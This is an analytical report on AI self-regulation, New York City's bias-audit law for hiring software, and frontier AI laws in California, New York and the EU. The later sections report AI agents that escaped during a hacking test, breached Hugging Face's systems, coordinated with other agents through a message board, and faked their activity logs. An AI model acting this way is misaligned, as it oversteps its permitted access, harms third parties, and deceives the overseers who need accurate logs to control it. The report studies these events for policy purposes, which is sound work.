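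That second result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for sanctions. A company that signs up freely is more likely to mean it than one that signs up only to escape a particular threat, which may do as little as it can. Regular inspections then give the willing company a reason to continue. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep their commitments. Self-regulation therefore seems to work worst for the companies that most need to change, and Short and Toffel conclude that it cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

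### Do AI companies meet the conditions?

These cases suggest four conditions for effective self-regulation: outsiders can observe a company's performance, one company's failure hurts the others, poor performers face sanctions, and a capable regulator backs the scheme. The table compares the cases with AI companies' voluntary schemes.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | 737 MAX certification | AI companies |
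|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable performance | Emissions were public but hard to compare | Inspectors and other executives see it; the public does not | Boeing knew more about MCAS than the FAA did | Partly, for public models; hardly at all for in-house ones |
| Shared cost of failure | Yes, through reputation | Yes, very high | Limited, since a rival could win the orders | Uncertain |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the CMA had not used | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, suspension | The FAA could refuse approval | Mostly bad publicity |
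| Capable regulator | Not for enforcing the codes | Yes | Strong powers but poor oversight | New or without powers |

Performance is harder to observe in AI than in the other industries. A nuclear plant's emergency shutdowns are easy to count, and INPO's members now report the same data in the same form. AI test results are often hard to repeat and can be misleading. Developers may also replace a model within months, whereas a reactor stays much the same for years. But AI developers could count near misses, such as the Medicare breach, and report them to each other in a common format, as nuclear operators do.

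It is less clear whether one AI company's failure harms the others. After OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, the Australian government announced plans for a dedicated regulator, which would presumably affect OpenAI's competitors too. But a scandal at one AI company could also send its customers to another. US nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions and competed less, as James Ellis, a former head of INPO, pointed out in a talk on why other industries have not copied INPO. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) lists three more differences from other industries: a single accident that transformed nuclear power, nearly identical technology and the absence of trade secrets. AI has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island, and its developers guard their methods closely.

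Those secrets would make INPO's inspections very hard to copy. INPO relies on borrowing engineers from one utility to inspect another, but Anthropic is unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers examine its unreleased models. INPO now has a similar problem. In an interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive says that the developers of new kinds of reactor want to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements so it can talk to some of them. It has had little contact with others, many of which are designing very small reactors. An AI scheme would probably need permanent inspectors who do not work for any developer.

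Even when a failure damages the whole industry, companies can respond by protecting the industry's image instead of fixing the problem. King and Lenox make this point about the chemical industry. Fishermen who overfish soon have fewer fish to catch, but pollution hurt chemical companies mainly through their reputation, which a trade association can also improve with publicity. Similarly, a hiring tool that rejects qualified women harms the applicants, while its developer may lose nothing unless somebody finds out.

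The voluntary AI schemes have few sanctions. The White House commitments of 2023 had no penalties, and a company can rewrite its own safety framework. Competition law may also make it risky for rivals to punish each other, a problem King and Lenox mention for trade associations generally. Insurance could help. Nuclear insurers have influence because utilities need their cover, but an AI company that could operate without insurance would have less reason to listen to insurers.

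Unlike Responsible Care, the White House AI commitments show no sign of having mainly attracted poor performers. The first companies to sign later scored higher than those that joined afterwards. But those scores measure disclosure, whereas King and Lenox measured pollution itself, and no comparable measure of harm exists for AI.

The last condition, a capable regulator, depends on both legal power and expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute has skilled testers but no legal power, and the EU's AI Office has legal power but few testers. An industry body like INPO could hire more specialists than either because it could pay what developers pay, but it would still need a regulator able to act on its findings, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom. Legal power alone would not be enough. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it did not give MCAS the scrutiny it needed.

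## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring software?

In 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require employers to have their hiring software audited for bias, but nobody knows whether hiring has become fairer since. Researchers had found 116 published audits by November 2024, but most of the employers they checked had published none, and outsiders can't tell which of those employers broke the law. The law doesn't limit how biased the software can be, and the agency that enforces it says it is not an expert in AI or discrimination.

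### What Local Law 144 requires

The city enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021 and assigned enforcement to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The department published two drafts of the detailed rules and held a public hearing on each, according to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs or promotions in the city. A tool qualifies if it produces a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

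A supermarket chain that used its hiring tool like this would have to get an independent auditor to calculate every year how applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities fare, and post a summary of the results on its website. It would also have to tell applicants that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. Applicants could ask for a different selection process, but the chain would not have to offer one unless another law required it, for example because of a disability.

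The tool's developer has no duties under the law, because the city can regulate local employers but not software companies based elsewhere. The chain therefore has to arrange an audit of a system whose training data and inner workings another company controls.

Under the New York City Administrative Code's *§ 20-872 Penalties*, the fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe from about $182,000 to $546,500.

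### How to calculate the impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares a group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose the tool selects 200 of 500 men and 90 of 300 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may be discriminatory. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". The tool in the example would have reached a ratio of exactly 0.8 if it had selected six more women, for a total of 96 out of 300.

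Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of even 0.2 without breaking this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, including the city's own, which the Commission on Human Rights enforces rather than DCWP. The idea behind Local Law 144 was that applicants would avoid employers with bad results, and that employers would want better software for fear of bad publicity or lawsuits.

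### What the ratio does not measure

The impact ratio doesn't account for applicants' qualifications. If a larger share of the men than of the women have the experience a job needs, a perfectly accurate tool gets a ratio below 1, while a tool that invites both at the same rate gets a 1. A low ratio is a reason to investigate a tool, but the ratio alone doesn't prove that the tool is fair or unfair.

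The ratio also doesn't show how much of a gap could be due to chance. If the tool had selected 20 of 50 men and 9 of 30 women, the ratio would again be 0.75. A tool that treated both sexes identically would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time with these 80 applicants, but less than once in 200 times with the original 800.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers use the median as their cut-off. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 1, meaning the two groups' shares are equal. But if recruiters read only the ten highest-ranked CVs, and nine of those are from men, the ratio of women to men among those ten is 0.11.

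The required audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could still get excellent results. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids drawing conclusions from very few people, but in practice it mostly removes Indigenous applicants from the results.

### How many employers published an audit?

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices as job seekers might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report the results for 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates.

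| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The first row is the fairer measure because employers usually post the notice with a job advertisement. Only 11 employers posted both documents. The students may have missed some documents, since they often clicked through 17 or more pages without finding anything. They also could not see any notices that employers sent directly to applicants, because they did not apply for jobs. When the researchers emailed the employers, two of the 26 that replied sent an audit.

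Outsiders cannot tell whether the 95% of these employers that posted nothing were breaking the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that the law did not apply to it, or might be hiding a bad result.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, because the same software can be covered at one company and not at another. If one supermarket chain gives the tool's score half the weight in its decisions, while a rival gives the score 40% and an interview 45%, the law covers only the first chain. Applicants and researchers can't see these weights, and the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

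Employers with poor results have a reason to interpret the law narrowly, since a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. They also said many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8 (about 2%, although the paper also says 96% were above 0.8). Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

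This pattern is what one would expect if employers withheld bad audit results, but it doesn't prove that they did. The auditors were giving their impressions, and nobody has a list of the unpublished audits.

Wright and colleagues suggest the law should cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Some employers would then have to pay for audits of software that barely affects their decisions, but a regulator could tell from the product whether the law applied.

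### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits*, a later study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), examined every audit the team could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the work and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights advocacy group.

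In this study, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier study counted individual ratios rather than audits, which could explain much of the gap between their results. A full audit can have 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If 2.3% of all ratios were low and they were spread at random, about four in ten audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios in the study involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

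Some of the audits reveal little about the tool. Auditors may use invented "test data" if an employer has too few real applicants, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which would give similar results for every group even if the real tool rejected every woman.

The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose a small employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. A larger employer's version selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The pooled ratio is 0.96, and both employers can publish it. Gerchick and colleagues think it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits that included results from the same analyses of tools made by HireVue. Readers often can't tell how much of the data came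 from the employer they are interested in.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for most applicants. The law requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, but not to estimate how much leaving them out could change the ratio.

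Gerchick and colleagues made that estimate by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. For example, the tool that selected 200 of 500 men and 90 of 300 women might also have had 100 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 90 ÷ 400, or 22.5%, and their ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.56. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 190 ÷ 400, or 47.5%, and the ratio would rise to 1.19. The true ratio could be anywhere between 0.56 and 1.19, although the published figure would be 0.75.

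Under this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, and the researchers accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%. Auditors could publish these ranges without collecting more data. They could also report how often the tool selected people who had not stated their race or sex, which would show whether it treated them very differently from everyone else.

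### Enforcement by complaint

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find employers that broke the law. It received only two complaints about hiring tools in the two years to June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a partly AI-written local news story. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool if nobody has told them the employer uses one, so complaints would probably be rare even if many employers ignored the law.

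People who did want to complain had trouble reaching the agency. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement in December 2025. Its staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, as reported in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to send the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.)

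Sources disagree about whether the agency had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the agency rarely used it. Either way, the agency could read what employers had published, and it did so for 32 companies.

DCWP found one problem among the 32 companies. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. Nobody has formally ruled on whether these were breaches. Neither review included employers that had published no audit, the ones most likely to be hiding something, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published one.

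### Technical help that the agency did not use

DCWP's commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) also describes an "education-first approach" to employers. Many regulators have too few AI specialists, but DCWP could have borrowed some from elsewhere in the city government. The Office of Technology and Innovation had advised it on the rules, yet DCWP did not consult that office when deciding whether companies had broken them. It also did not use its own "Enforcement Workbook", which set out the formal procedure.

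The Comptroller's office does not specialise in AI either, but it found at least 17 potential breaches. Someone reading carefully would probably have caught many of them. For example, the law requires employers to disclose the date when they first used the tool, and an official with a checklist could notice if it was missing. Gerchick and colleagues could not find this date in 86% of the audits.

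The fines therefore gave employers little reason to worry. The maximum fines for one year exceed the $365,000 that iTutorGroup agreed to pay in 2023 to settle a federal case about software that rejected older applicants. But in 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144, and the state auditors described enforcement as rare. An employer with a bad audit result could reasonably conclude that publishing it was riskier than breaking the law.

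Better reviews would have caught more faulty audits, and a working complaints line would have helped applicants who knew about a tool. Neither would have done much about an employer that quietly decided it was exempt. Employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them is therefore the most serious of these problems, and the only one that DCWP could not largely fix with better staff work. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool. Registration would give officials a list to check, but it would work best with a clearer definition of which tools the law covers.

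### What the law achieved

The law did give the public information it probably would not have had otherwise. Gerchick and colleagues compiled the 116 audits, which came from 31 organisations, including some software vendors, into a public dataset. The law also created work for independent auditors, 11 of whom appear in the dataset.

The law also changed what some employers did. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law's main benefit may be that it makes employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them.

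But dropping a tool does not necessarily make hiring fairer. The law does not require employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, who may be more or less biased than the software, so an applicant who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether a person would treat her better. Researchers also can't easily track the ratios over time. They found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some new reports had replaced the old ones at the same web address.

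### What has changed since the state audit

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to explain how to complain, train its staff, track complaints, consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It also said it would interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

However, DCWP declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process to find breaches that nobody had complained about. It also refused to investigate all 17 of the auditors' findings, but said it might look at some. The agency cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because the agency had hardly looked for such evidence.

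A new city government has since given DCWP more money and staff. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The agency also has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, though the law firm could earn fees from helping clients with such investigations, so it has some reason to stress the risk. More staff could fix the poor reviews, but they would not change the definition that lets employers decide they are exempt.

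A city council bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP, with its own online complaints portal. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose fines. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. In October the council held its first citywide hearing on AI with representatives of large technology companies. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

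A low ratio may now be less risky for employers. The Trump administration is attacking the federal rules against "disparate impact", meaning practices that disadvantage a group even if nobody intended it. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, describes those rules as crucial protection against unfair hiring software (Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*). If federal agencies stop acting on low ratios, employers may be more willing to publish them, but they would also have less reason to fix the tools, since Local Law 144 does not require them to.

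## What do laws on frontier developers add to the companies' own rules?

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce risks of large-scale harm and to give regulators information about those models. Both laws allow fines for breaches. In California, each company writes its own safety policy and decides how much risk to accept. The EU's AI Office can go further by testing a model and ordering changes to it. Neither California nor the AI Office appears to have fined a developer under these rules by early December 2026. US officials have so far relied mostly on older laws.

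### How SB 53 turns a company's policy into a duty

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text.

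A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

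The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased weights and risks from in-house use. But the law doesn't say how strict the thresholds or safeguards must be. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

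With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which can go in the technical report that most companies already release. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. The fine for breaking these rules is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers share some of these duties but don't face the fine.

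SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is very little for these companies. One with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 26 minutes. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied its fines to the cost of the computing used to train a model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, those fines could have reached 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The first fine for a model that took $300 million of computing to train could have been $30 million. Late changes to SB 53 cut its maximum fine from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Companies may therefore worry more about the publicity and the investigation than about the fine.

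### What counts as a breach when the company wrote the rule?

The first public accusation that a company had violated California's new AI safety law came within six weeks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with a high cybersecurity risk. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach that level. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had not put the safeguards in place.

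OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. But it said it had no definitive test for this and relied on indirect ones. A court would therefore have to decide both what OpenAI's rule meant and whether the model met a condition that nobody can yet measure well.

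SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. It excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, so OpenAI's claim that it had complied could be lawful even if it was wrong. But the exemption covers only statements, so if a court rejected OpenAI's reading of its framework, an honest misunderstanding might not excuse the missing safeguards.

The second accusation is that OpenAI broke a clearer promise. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6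 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI instead published assessments under its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says these don't cover loss of control.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires companies to publish a summary of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks. If the accusation is right, the maximum fine could be $3 million or $12 million, because it is unclear under the law whether three releases with four missing tiers each count as three violations or twelve.

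Companies may respond to these disputes by making vaguer promises. It is easier to show that a developer broke a promise to give every model a tier than a promise of "appropriate assessment". A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore legally drop a promise like Anthropic's old commitment to pause. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the only requirement is that "once you’ve set the rules, you have to follow through".

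The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The breach that nobody had to report

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

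In August 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems the month before "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The incident had seemed clearly reportable. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board that other agents were using, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

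Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why some incidents need not be reported. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

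When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. It has since emerged that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the evidence of deception. The breach also happened during a test of hacking skills, not deception. But it would still be hard to prove a materially increased risk of catastrophe, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

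Arnold and Llerena point out that officials need a report to work out whether an incident shows greater risk, but companies have to report only the incidents that do. They suggest requiring reports of any event that reveals unexpected abilities or a security failure. Those reports could be brief at first, with details to follow.

The same problem arises elsewhere. New York and Illinois have passed laws that define a critical safety incident in the same way.

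### Protection for employees who speak up

When an incident falls outside the reporting rules, the public may learn about it only from an employee. SB 53 protects employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

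However, these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises such changes for narrowing who qualifies. "Illusion" may be too strong, since other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report breaches of SB 53. But a contractor who tests models for a developer is in a weaker position than a permanent employee doing the same work. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised figures on employees' reports each year, which should show whether anyone uses the protections.

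### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, as in California, and will also have to register with the state.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, is much closer to SB 53 and has the same $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

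*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services with the power to write detailed rules. This may be the most important remaining difference between the New York and California laws, since California's emergency office has no comparable general power under SB 53. If companies' frameworks turn out to be too vague, New York may be able to ask for more detail without passing another law.

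These state laws may not last long. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). No member of Congress had formally introduced the bill when Newsweek published the article.

### Do rules age faster than the technology?

SB 53 was less than seven months old when it failed to cover the Hugging Face breach. The gap arose because legislators chose to narrow a broader version of the bill. According to the legislature's own analysis, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. The legal scholar Aram Gavoor has argued for self-regulation on the grounds that AI changes too fast for the law to keep up, but new technology did not cause this gap.

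The computing threshold is a better example of a rule that could become outdated. If developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach the same capability, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and the law would not cover it. To address this, SB 53 has a state department recommend new definitions every year, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

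The duty to follow a framework should age more slowly, because the company can update the framework whenever its models change. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for exactly this reason. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, adds that disclosure gives governments the evidence they need to write better rules later. (One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

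Company rules can also change too quickly. Anthropic rewrote its policy within months, and some of its revisions removed promises that had become inconvenient. A law can be slow to change, but at least a company cannot change it alone.

### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

The EU's rules reach more companies. According to the European Commission, every developer of a general-purpose model must document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The developer must also give certain information to companies that build products on the model. For example, the maker of the hiring tool should receive documentation from the developer of the language model inside it. If the documentation doesn't arrive, the maker can now complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel.

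Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. These include weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, which are similar to the risks in OpenAI's framework, as well as threats to fundamental rights. California's SB 53 doesn't cover threats to fundamental rights, so it would not count a model that discriminated against millions of people without killing anyone as a catastrophic risk.

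The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has not. The code is voluntary, but Meta still has to meet the duties. Christoph reports that the Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that sign, and that others can expect more requests for information. The AI Office has about 40 safety staff, which limits how many companies it can examine closely.

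Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to act in stages. It can first demand documents. If those are not enough, or its Scientific Panel issues an alert, it can test the model itself and request access to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to withdraw the model. The company can offer commitments to avoid this, and the Commission can make them legally binding. Unlike under SB 53, the regulator has a say in the commitments before they become enforceable.

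| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
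| Who seeks or imposes the fine | The Attorney General, through a court | The Attorney General | The European Commission |

The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. But developers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The AI Office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal discussions of a company's practices. These can solve problems faster than a formal case, and the office held them even before it could issue fines. However, outsiders can't easily tell whether a dialogue has made a model safer or only postponed a dispute.

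### Enforcement under older laws

California's most forceful action so far relies at least partly on laws that are not specific to AI. In February 2026 its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was building an AI accountability programme while investigating sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He then opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and in late September served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

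California sued OpenAI in November. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

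SB 53 could still be relevant, because an unfair competition claim in California can be based on the breach of another law. But under the older laws, the state doesn't have to show that the breach met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

A subpoena can also cover questions that a company would rather avoid. OpenAI had let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the breach, but limited them to an 18-day period. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Both are among the main issues in the state's complaint.

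The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is taking a similar approach. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* notes that reports of a widening FTC inquiry came the day before California announced its subpoena. The agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives.

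The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in almost any industry, so it doesn't need a law on AI. But without an agreed standard, a court would have to decide which safeguards are adequate. The FTC's powers also don't require companies to test their models. Laws like SB 53 can help by requiring companies to publish their safety policies. Officials can then compare a company's policy with what it did, and a false claim could count as deception.

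Other states have used older laws too. Florida sued OpenAI in June, claiming that the company had hidden serious risks from ChatGPT's users (Fortune, 2026). After the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

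### Has company behaviour changed?

The clearest change is in companies' written rules. OpenAI's new framework includes loss of control, a risk that its older one reportedly does not assess, and the new framework's four categories match four of the five examples that the European Commission gives. The law therefore seems to have made OpenAI promise to assess an additional risk. Because of the missing tiers, it is unclear whether OpenAI has assessed it.

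Changes in how companies build and test models are harder to trace to the law. After its own assessment of Astra's hacking abilities, OpenAI paused some internal work on the model in August until it had stronger security (Fortune, 2026). It also began rewriting its safety rules because of the agents' escape, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In both cases, the danger seems to have mattered more than the threat of a fine.

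Even the legislators responsible for SB 53 have trouble judging its effect. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

### Do these laws protect large companies from rivals?

Safety rules usually cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A compliance team that costs $5 million a year takes up 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.025% at one that earns $20 billion. California and New York deal with this by placing the heaviest duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. The EU gives small companies less protection. The cap on its fines is never below €15 million, which would be 15% of revenue for a company that earns €100 million, although the Commission could impose a smaller fine.

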